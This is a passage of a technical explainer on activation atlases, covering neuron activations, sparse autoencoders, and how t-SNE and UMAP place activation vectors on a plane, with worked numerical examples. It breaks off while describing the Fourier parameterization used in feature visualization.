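# Activation atlases and two-dimensional maps of what neural networks have learned

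## What is being mapped: activations, neurons and learned features

An activation atlas is a two-dimensional map of what one layer of a trained neural network represents. To make one, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the numbers the layer computes for each input, and arrange these records on a plane with similar ones close together. They then divide the plane into cells and put a picture in each cell to represent the records in it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in the online journal Distill in 2019, presented the method and applied it to an image classifier. Related maps now exist for language models, for the neurons of a network, and for units that a second network learns from the first. These maps look similar, but a point can represent different things in different maps.

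Researchers draw maps because a network's activations are numerous and unlabeled. A single photograph can produce a hundred thousand of them at one layer.

### How a layer produces an activation vector

A neural network is made up of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. In the networks discussed here, it outputs this total, or zero if the total is negative, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Training sets the weights and constants.

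A patch of four grey pixels has brightness 0.9 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.2 in the bottom row. It is the input to a layer of three neurons whose constants are all zero. Neuron A adds the top row and subtracts the bottom row, which gives 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.3. Neuron B adds the left column and subtracts the right, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.1. Neuron C does the reverse of A, which gives −1.3, so it outputs 0. The list (1.3, 0.1, 0) is the layer's activation vector for this patch. The table includes two more patches.

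| Patch (top row / bottom row) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 0.9, 0.7 / 0.1, 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2: 0.8, 0.6 / 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3: 0.1, 0.2 / 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Each row is a point in a three-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron. Patches 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart, and patches 1 and 3 are 1.9 apart. These distances depend on the neurons' activations and only indirectly on the pixels. For example, a patch with 0.8 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.1 in the bottom row has different pixels from patch 1 but lands on the same point.

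A convolutional network applies the same neurons at every position of an image. If the three neurons move over an image of four by four pixels in steps of two, they produce four activation vectors, one for each quarter. Deeper layers do the same with the previous layer's vectors instead of pixels, so each position there covers a larger region of the image and overlaps with its neighbours. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a forerunner of the atlas, represents a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the neurons. A column through the cube at one position is a spatial activation, and an atlas of an image model collects these activations. In a language model, the positions are tokens, the short pieces the model splits its text into, and a layer produces one vector for each token.

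### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

The best-known atlases depict one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside nine modules that run filters of several sizes side by side. Papers on atlases treat each module as one layer and call them mixed3a to mixed5b. At mixed4c, in the middle of the network, a photograph produces 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers, one for each position in a 14 by 14 grid. The earlier mixed3b produces 784 vectors of 480 numbers, and the last module, mixed5b, produces 49 vectors of 1,024. Each layer has its own activation space, and a distance in one has no fixed meaning in another.

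InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that crowd workers checked against nouns from a dictionary database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. The yearly contest built on ImageNet used 1,000 classes and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. Of those classes, 120 are dog breeds, which may partly explain a large region of fur in an atlas.

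The network won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, so the right label was missing from its five best guesses for one image in fifteen. That result used seven trained copies of the network and 144 crops of each image. An atlas depicts a single copy, which had an error of 10.07% with one crop per image. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25% and the contest's classification track ended, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

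InceptionV1 is long obsolete as a classifier, but researchers still study it, partly because so many people already have. *Building Blocks* gives another reason for choosing it, which is that its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Methods may therefore look better on InceptionV1 than they would on a network that wasn't picked for its legibility. The survey of the network is also incomplete, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists dashboards showing all of its learned features at once as future work.

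### Why single neurons are a poor unit

The obvious way to survey a layer is to examine its neurons one at a time and record what each responds to. This works well for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in mixed3b detect curves in particular orientations, and after thousands of hours of such study they hold that the typical neuron is understandable. But they also describe neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property that the three share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also undermine any analysis of connections, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 relations.

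One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap, but this does limited harm because only a few features occur in any one input.

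Superposition cannot fully explain why a neuron has more than one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one situation, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise divide its probability equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always divides its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

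Even if every neuron in a layer responded to a single concept, a list of those neurons would not fully describe what the layer represents, because networks use neurons in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about what English can express than its words do. An atlas shows the combinations of neurons that actually occur. A newer approach looks for better basic units than individual neurons.

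### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first, which they leave unchanged. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into a list $f$ of $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

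$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, which makes the following quantity small on average over many activation vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalizes a poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the entries of $f$, which are never negative, and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$. This penalty pushes most entries to zero. The decoder approximates the activation vector as a sum, $x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_d$. An SAE feature is one of the $m$ units. It has a fixed direction $d_i$ in activation space, called its decoder vector, and an activation $f_i$ that varies with the input.

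An example with two neurons and three features shows the effect. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants are zero. The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and also twice the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the entries of $f$ add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so minimising the penalty selects the explanation with a single feature. The first neuron is active for both the first and third features, so someone who looked only at that neuron would call it polysemantic.

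Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the image model. A neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations broke down mainly into three features: two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. With a larger $\lambda$, the double detector shrank and the single ones grew, so the features found depend partly on a setting the experimenter chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description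 after the fact.

### What a point can stand for

There are thus several kinds of object to put on a map, and closeness has a different meaning for each.

| A point is | Its coordinates before projection | Two points are close when |
|---|---|---|
| an input, or one position in it | its activation vector | the layer's neurons respond to both in similar amounts |
| a neuron | its activations over a fixed set of inputs | both neurons fire on the same inputs |
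| an SAE feature | its decoder vector | both features stand for similar combinations of neurons |
| a text description of a feature | numbers that a language model assigns to the text's meaning | the two descriptions mean similar things |

The same data can produce both a map of inputs and a map of neurons. In the small table of patches above, each row gives a point on a map of patches, and each column gives a point on a map of neurons. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) made both kinds of map from the activations of a small classifier's 17,280 neurons on 9,984 test images, projecting the table once by rows and once by columns. Clusters on their map of images are sets of images, usually of one class, while clusters on their map of neurons are sets of neurons that tend to be active together. The neuron clusters don't directly show which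 images resemble each other.

Which neurons count as close also depends on how distance is measured. In the small table, neuron B is slightly nearer to C than to A in a straight line (1.42 against 1.44), because B's activations are all small. But B points in almost the same direction as A and is at right angles to C. The angle is therefore the better measure for finding neurons that fire together.

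Researchers usually measure how similar two SAE features are by the angle between their decoder vectors. Bricken and colleagues used the directions of these vectors for their map, which they drew with UMAP, a common projection method. Features can also be similar in when they fire or in which next words they make more likely, but these measures can disagree. When Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two language models that differed only in their random starting points, the two versions of a feature for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in when they fired but only 0.23 in their effects on the vocabulary. Much of that gap seems to be noise over words that neither model would have predicted anyway, and a measure restricted to the words that actually came next agreed far better with the firing pattern. Still, features that are close together on a map based on one measure may not be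 similar by another.

A single image position is one point on an atlas of inputs, but it may activate a dozen SAE features at once, and those could be scattered across a feature map. An empty area between two features on the map does not mean that no input falls between them, because an input's activation vector is a sum of several features.

Maps built from text descriptions of features are a further step away from the network. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model write a short explanation of each of 36,864 SAE features, based on the 16 passages that activated the feature most. They then placed the features by the meaning of those explanations. Several features for bullets, arrows and menu symbols have nearly interchangeable explanations. Such features are placed close together whatever their decoder vectors are, and two features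 with almost the same direction can be placed far apart if their explanations stress different things. The coordinates come from the explanations alone, although Marcílio-Jr and Eler write that their projection serves to visualize "the activation latent structure".

### The maps before 2019

In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, arranged 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by the vector of 4,096 numbers that the second-to-last layer of a classifier computed for each. He used t-SNE, a projection method designed to keep near neighbours together. Karpathy also drew a version with coloured seams between adjacent pictures, bright red where their vectors were far apart, to show where the two-dimensional layout distorted the original distances. The map shows a whole dataset at once, but it consists only of photographs, so a viewer has to guess which shared property placed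 two of them side by side. It also uses one vector for each whole image, so it cannot separate a dog from the lawn behind it.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers*, came closer to the later atlas on this last point. They mapped image patches by their activations at one convolutional layer of another classifier, VGG-16. At a late layer, the neighbourhoods contained car parts, insects or dog faces. At an earlier layer, they contained slanted lines, fur or the texture of water. The map still showed real patches, so viewers still had to guess what in each patch the network had responded to.

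Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used a map as an intermediate step. Researchers could already generate an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron, but if the neuron responded to varied pictures, the result was often a jumble. For the output neuron of a class such as "bell pepper", they took the class's roughly 1,300 training images, recorded 4,096 activations for each at the same late layer, compressed these to 50 numbers and projected them to the plane with t-SNE. They divided the plane into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each, and used each average as the starting point for generating an image. The results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "grocery store" neuron produced images of rows of produce as well as a shopfront. For some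 of the produce images, the network ranked custard apple or fig above grocery store.

This method produced pictures of what excites a neuron, which Karpathy's map lacks, but it covered one neuron at a time and didn't show the layer as a whole. It also took its clusters from the flattened layout, so any error in where t-SNE placed the images affected the choice of facets. The 2019 atlas put everything on a single map, as Karpathy's did, but replaced the photographs with generated images. It sampled one random position from each of a million ImageNet images. Each cell shows an image optimized to match the average activation vector of the positions that fell there.

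## How t-SNE and UMAP place points on a plane

Each of the million image positions in the 2019 atlas had hundreds of activations, but a point on a map has only two coordinates. Two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances among so many high-dimensional points, so a projection method has to favour some relations over others. t-SNE and UMAP favour the relation between a point and its nearest neighbours, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, favours the large distances. In *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) call t-SNE and UMAP the de facto standard for visualizing high-dimensional data.

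### PCA, a linear projection

PCA subtracts the average vector $\bar{x}$ from every activation vector. It then finds the direction $u_1$ in which the points vary most, and the direction $u_2$, at right angles to $u_1$, in which they vary most after that. The position of $x$ on the map is

$$y = \big(u_1 \cdot (x-\bar{x}),\;\; u_2 \cdot (x-\bar{x})\big)$$

In a linear projection, each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, with the same weights for every point. The axes therefore mean the same thing everywhere on the map, unlike in t-SNE or UMAP.

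PCA never increases the distance between points, so close points stay close. But points that differ only in the discarded directions land on top of each other, and a viewer cannot tell them from true neighbours. If the activations of a 512-neuron layer varied equally in every direction, two axes would capture about 0.4% of the variance. Activations in real layers vary more in some directions than in others, so less is lost, but the loss can still hide clusters. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, note that linear methods such as classical scaling, a close relative of PCA, tend to destroy salient structure when they reduce data to two or three dimensions.

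PCA is still useful as a preliminary step. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), who introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE. PCA can also supply the starting positions of the points.

### t-SNE: neighbour probabilities

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It first turns distances into probabilities. For a point $x_i$, every other point $x_j$ gets the probability

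$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}, \qquad p_{i|i}=0$$

The weights follow a Gaussian (bell) curve centred on $x_i$, so nearby points get most of the probability. The scale $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Suppose four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at −2 and D at 3. The squared distances from A to B, C and D are 1, 4 and 9. With a scale of 1, the three weights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each weight by this sum gives neighbour probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

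Users do not choose the scales themselves. They choose one number for the whole map, the perplexity, which is defined for each point as

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If $k$ neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is $k$, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. For A, the entropy is 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7. With a scale of 2, A's probabilities would be 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and its perplexity would be 2.8.

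For each point, the program searches for the scale $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity. B also needs a scale of 1 to reach a perplexity of 1.7, because its distances to the other points are also 1, 2 and 3. C is more isolated, with neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 5, and needs a scale of about 1.4. If every distance in a region doubled, the scales would double too and the probabilities would stay the same. A t-SNE map is therefore a poor guide to how dense a region was in the original space.

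Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and most current programs default to 30. *Preserving global structure*, a guide to one of these programs, openTSNE, says that low perplexities emphasize local structure and high ones preserve more of the global structure.

The probabilities are not yet symmetric. C is only a moderately likely neighbour of A, at 0.18, but A is C's nearest neighbour, at 0.78. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$:

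$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

For A and C this gives (0.18 + 0.78) / 8 = 0.12. The averaging matters most for outliers. An outlier is an unlikely neighbour of every other point, but its own probabilities still add up to 1, so the averages stay large enough to affect where the program places it.

### t-SNE: weights in the plane

Each point $x_i$ has a position $y_i$ on the map. t-SNE computes similarities between these positions with a different curve:

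$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}$$

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It has a heavy tail, so it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances.

The heavy tail addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but in the plane, doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. A point can therefore have far more points at a moderate distance in the original space than the plane has room for at the matching distance. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space. Moderately distant points ended up too far out, and their many weak attractions together pulled the points towards the centre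 of the map, closing the gaps between clusters.

A weight of 0.018 corresponds to a map distance of 2 on SNE's curve, $\exp(-d^2)$, and 7.3 on the heavy-tailed curve. For a weight of 0.78, the distances are 0.50 and 0.53. The heavy-tailed curve therefore keeps close neighbours at roughly the same spacing while giving moderately distant points much more room.

### t-SNE: moving the points

The program looks for positions that make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

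$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss penalises separating true neighbours much more than putting unrelated points side by side. If a pair has $p = 0.2$ but the map gives it $q = 0.02$, the pair adds 0.46 to the loss. With the values reversed, its term is −0.05, and the only penalty is indirect, because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a larger share for this pair leaves less for the others.

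The program reduces the cost by gradient descent, which means moving all the points repeatedly by small steps in the direction that lowers it. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j)$$

and step $t$ updates its position to

$$y_i^{(t)} = y_i^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} + \alpha\,\big(y_i^{(t-1)}-y_i^{(t-2)}\big)$$

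Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the previous movement carries over. Two points attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller.

Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions close to the origin and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ still add up to 1 and cannot match the inflated values, so attraction dominates and the points form tight clusters. The empty space between the clusters lets them move past one another into a better arrangement. Current programs usually multiply by 12 for 250 steps.

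On 6,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, the resulting map separated the ten digits almost perfectly, although the labels served only to colour the points. A variant used all 60,000 training images to compute the probabilities. Predicting each digit from its nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.13% with the variant's two coordinates, against 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values. The map therefore kept, and slightly sharpened, the distinctions between digits, but it did not necessarily keep the distances between images.

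### UMAP: a weighted graph of neighbours

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives its method, Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, from topology and category theory. The computation builds a weighted graph and then draws it.

The program first finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point, where $k$ is the setting n_neighbors. For each point it records the distance $\rho_i$ to the nearest neighbour. The edge from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ then gets the weight

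$$v_{i\to j} = e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-\rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

and points outside the $k$ nearest get no edge. The program chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the point's $k$ edges add up to $\log_2 k$. For A in the example, with $k = 3$, the nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and the weights have to add up to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58. A scale of 1.13 achieves this, with weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 for B, C and D. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so no point is left unattached.

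As in t-SNE, the two directions of an edge can differ. The edge from A to D has weight 0.17, and the edge from D to A has weight 0.48. UMAP combines them with a formula for the union of two events:

$$v_{ij} = v_{i\to j}+v_{j\to i}-v_{i\to j}\,v_{j\to i}$$

If the weights were independent probabilities that each edge exists, this would be the probability that at least one edge exists. For A and D it gives 0.57, which is higher than the weight in either direction.

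### UMAP: drawing the graph

In the plane, UMAP uses a curve with two adjustable constants:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

With $a = b = 1$ it is the same as t-SNE's curve, and the defaults of about 1.6 and 0.9 are not far off. The stated objective is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j}\left[v_{ij}\ln\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\ln\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right]$$

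The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP doesn't divide the weights by a total $Z$, so it can adjust one pair without using the positions of all the other points.

A million points form about 500 billion pairs, too many to process at every step. UMAP therefore uses negative sampling. It goes through the graph's edges and selects each with probability $v_{ij}$. It pulls the two ends of a selected edge together, then picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one of the two ends away from them. These moves shrink to zero over the run.

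The n_neighbors setting is one of the two that most change a UMAP map. A small value captures fine detail but tends to break the data into many disconnected pieces, while a large value captures the broad layout and averages out the detail. McInnes and colleagues tested this on points scattered at random through a cube, which have no finer structure, and low values still produced apparent structure.

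The other setting, min_dist, affects only the drawing stage and leaves the graph of neighbours unchanged. The program fits $a$ and $b$ to a curve that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then decays exponentially. Moving points closer together than min_dist barely improves the layout's score, so a larger value spreads out dense clumps and makes them easier to see. McInnes and colleagues regard min_dist as an essentially aesthetic parameter.

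### Attraction and repulsion

The two methods have different origins and different formulas, but they move points in much the same way. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, wrote both gradients in one notation. Up to constant factors, and with $a = b = 1$, they are

$$\text{t-SNE:}\quad \sum_j v_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\;-\;\frac{n}{Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2\,(y_i-y_j)$$

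$$\text{UMAP:}\quad \sum_j v_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\;-\;\gamma\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,(y_i-y_j)$$

For t-SNE, $v_{ij}$ is $n\,p_{ij}$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ is 1 in UMAP's stated objective. In both formulas, the first sum pulls neighbours together and the second pushes all points apart.

UMAP's clusters are tighter than t-SNE's, with more white space between them, but these formulas seem to predict looser ones. For the 70,000 MNIST digits, $n/Z$ ends up near 0.01, so UMAP's repulsion should be about a hundred times stronger than t-SNE's.

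Negative sampling explains the discrepancy, because it leaves out nearly all of the repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what remains on average. Instead of a weight close to 1, the repulsion on point $i$ has a weight of

$$\frac{d_i\,m}{2n}$$

where $m$ is the number of random points per edge and $d_i$ is the total weight of the point's edges, usually close to $\log_2 k$. With 15 neighbours, five random points and 70,000 digits, this is about 0.00014. Böhm and colleagues had reached a similar figure by experiment. They wrote a version of UMAP that computes all the repulsion, and had to lower $\gamma$ to 0.0001 before it reproduced the usual map. The weight also falls as the dataset grows, to about 0.00001 for a million points.

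UMAP does not minimize its stated objective. In one test, Damrich and Hamprecht applied it to 1,000 points that already lay in a plane, spread evenly over a ring, and started it from the points' original positions. UMAP squeezed the ring until its band was almost as thin as a line. This layout scored 70,235 on the stated objective, where lower is better, while a layout with all points infinitely far apart scored 62,959. Thin, crisp strands on a UMAP map may therefore come from the method rather than the data.

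The computed edge weights also matter less than the theory suggests. Böhm and colleagues gave every edge of a 15-neighbour graph the same weight, and both methods still produced nearly the same maps. Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the nonzero weights on a dataset of worm cells, and the map still looked similar. The layout depends mostly on which points are neighbours and how strong the repulsion is.

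Keeping t-SNE's exaggeration factor on throughout the run, instead of only at the start, strengthens attraction relative to repulsion. On the MNIST digits, a factor of 4 gave a map much like UMAP's, with similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 grouped together. A factor of 30 joined all the clusters. The factor of 4 also preserved less local detail, keeping 12% of each image's 15 nearest neighbours among the 15 nearest on the map, compared with 34% for standard t-SNE.

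Böhm and colleagues also generated 20 clusters spaced evenly along a line in 50 dimensions and started the points at random positions on the map. Standard t-SNE separated the 20 clusters but did not preserve their order. Multiplying the attraction by 30 recovered the line, but the individual clusters almost disappeared. A layer's activations can therefore look like separate categories or a continuum depending on the settings as well as the network. Böhm and colleagues recommend standard t-SNE for fine clusters and local neighbourhoods, and stronger attraction for gradual transitions.

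Damrich and colleagues made the link between t-SNE and UMAP more exact by defining a family of maps with one adjustable constant, which roughly sets the sum of all the weights $w_{ij}$. A larger constant requires larger weights, so neighbours have to move closer together. On the MNIST digits, t-SNE corresponds to a constant of about 7 million and UMAP to one of about 490 million. They suggest comparing several maps along this range to avoid reading too much into the features of one.

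### The effect of the starting positions

UMAP's early reputation rested partly on the claim that it preserves global structure, the arrangement of clusters relative to one another, better than t-SNE. Becht and colleagues argued this in 2019 using data from hundreds of thousands of single cells. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) noted that the comparison had changed the starting positions as well as the algorithm. The t-SNE programs started from random positions, while UMAP started from a rough layout computed directly from the neighbour graph by a method called Laplacian eigenmaps.

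They reran the tests on the same three datasets, starting each method both ways. One score was the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map. The other was the correlation between points' positions on a map of the full data and their positions on maps of random subsamples.

| Method and start | Preservation of distances (three datasets) | Reproducibility (three datasets) |
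|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The starting positions of the points mattered far more than the choice of method. With an informative start, neither method was consistently better at preserving distances, and with a random start both did badly. Kobak and Linderman found no evidence that the UMAP algorithm itself preserved global structure better. Their data came from cells, not activations, but the explanation is general. Both algorithms mainly pull close neighbours together, and the arrangement of distant points has little influence on them. Kobak and Linderman also sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random starts, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a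 tangled web with tears, while both reproduced the circle from informative starts.

A random start can also split a group in two. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes a UMAP map of blood cells in which one cell type appeared on opposite sides of a large cluster. The two halves shared many neighbours, so the gap between them was artificial.

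Kobak and Berens (2019) argue in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that a random start imposes its own structure on a map more than a PCA start does, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the random seed. Most t-SNE programs now start from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024). Random starts were the norm when Karpathy's map and other early t-SNE maps were made, so the relative positions of distant regions in those maps deserve little weight unless their makers chose another start.

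A map can be unstable even when its points start in good positions. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) found in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* that t-SNE scored well on unaltered data but that small changes to the input could alter visible clusters and trajectories.

### A guarantee for well-separated clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that if the input consists of roughly spherical clusters that are far enough apart, gradient descent on the t-SNE objective produces a map that also separates them. Arora and colleagues' proof covers a broad family of cluster shapes, including points drawn from well-separated Gaussians.

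Early exaggeration suggests why this works. At the start all the points are close together, so every $w_{ij}$ is near 1. Attraction dominates, and each step moves a point towards the weighted average of its neighbours. If nearly all its neighbours are in its own cluster, that cluster contracts, and the few weak links to other clusters cannot merge the clusters. Cai and Ma (2022) proved that, for large datasets, this phase is equivalent to spectral clustering, an established method for finding groups in a graph.

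The separation condition is demanding. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues on real datasets that have clear clusters but do not meet it. t-SNE failed to show those clusters faithfully even after reasonable tuning. The guarantee also covers only whether clusters come out separate, not their size or spacing on the map. Bergam and colleagues prove that data with almost no separation between clusters can produce the same well-separated islands on a t-SNE map, so the guarantee does not work in reverse.

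## Turning a region of the map into a picture, an example or a label

t-SNE and UMAP give every activation vector a position on the plane, but nobody can read a million dots. Each region needs something to represent the vectors in it. Karpathy's map used photographs, the 2019 atlas uses images that a program generates, and maps of language models use passages of text or short written labels.

### Generating an image from noise

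Training changes a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version that the atlas later adopted. The program starts from random noise and repeats four steps:

1. Shift, rescale and rotate the image by small random amounts.
2. Run it through the network and compute an objective, which is a score for how well the activations fit the chosen pattern.
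3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the objective.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the objective.

Neuron A in the earlier example adds the two top pixels of a patch and subtracts the two bottom ones, so its gradient is +1 for each top pixel and −1 for each bottom pixel. Patch 2, with 0.8 and 0.6 above 0.2 and 0.2, gives an activation of 1.0. A step of 0.1 along the gradient changes the patch to 0.9 and 0.7 above 0.1 and 0.1, and the activation rises to 1.4. In a deep network the gradient changes after every step, so the program needs many steps (2,560 in *Feature Visualization*).

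The objective can be the activation of a neuron at one position, its average over all positions, or the logit of a class. Logits gave better images than class probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes.

Without the random changes in the first step, the result is usually fine noise that activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognizable. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. The noise arises partly because many networks skip positions between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Random movement favours shapes that still activate the neuron when the image shifts by a pixel over patterns that must line up exactly with the pixel grid. At each step, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by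 up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Other ways to suppress the noise have drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step also removes real edges. Using a second network trained to produce realistic images gives the most photographic results, but a viewer can't tell which details came from that network and which came from the one under study.

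### The Fourier parameterization

The program can also store the image in a different form. Any image is a sum of waves, with coarse waves for broad areas of light and dark and fine waves for edges and grain. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the coarse waves are much stronger. The program therefore optimizes a list $z$ of wave coefficients instead of pixels, and computes the image as

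$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

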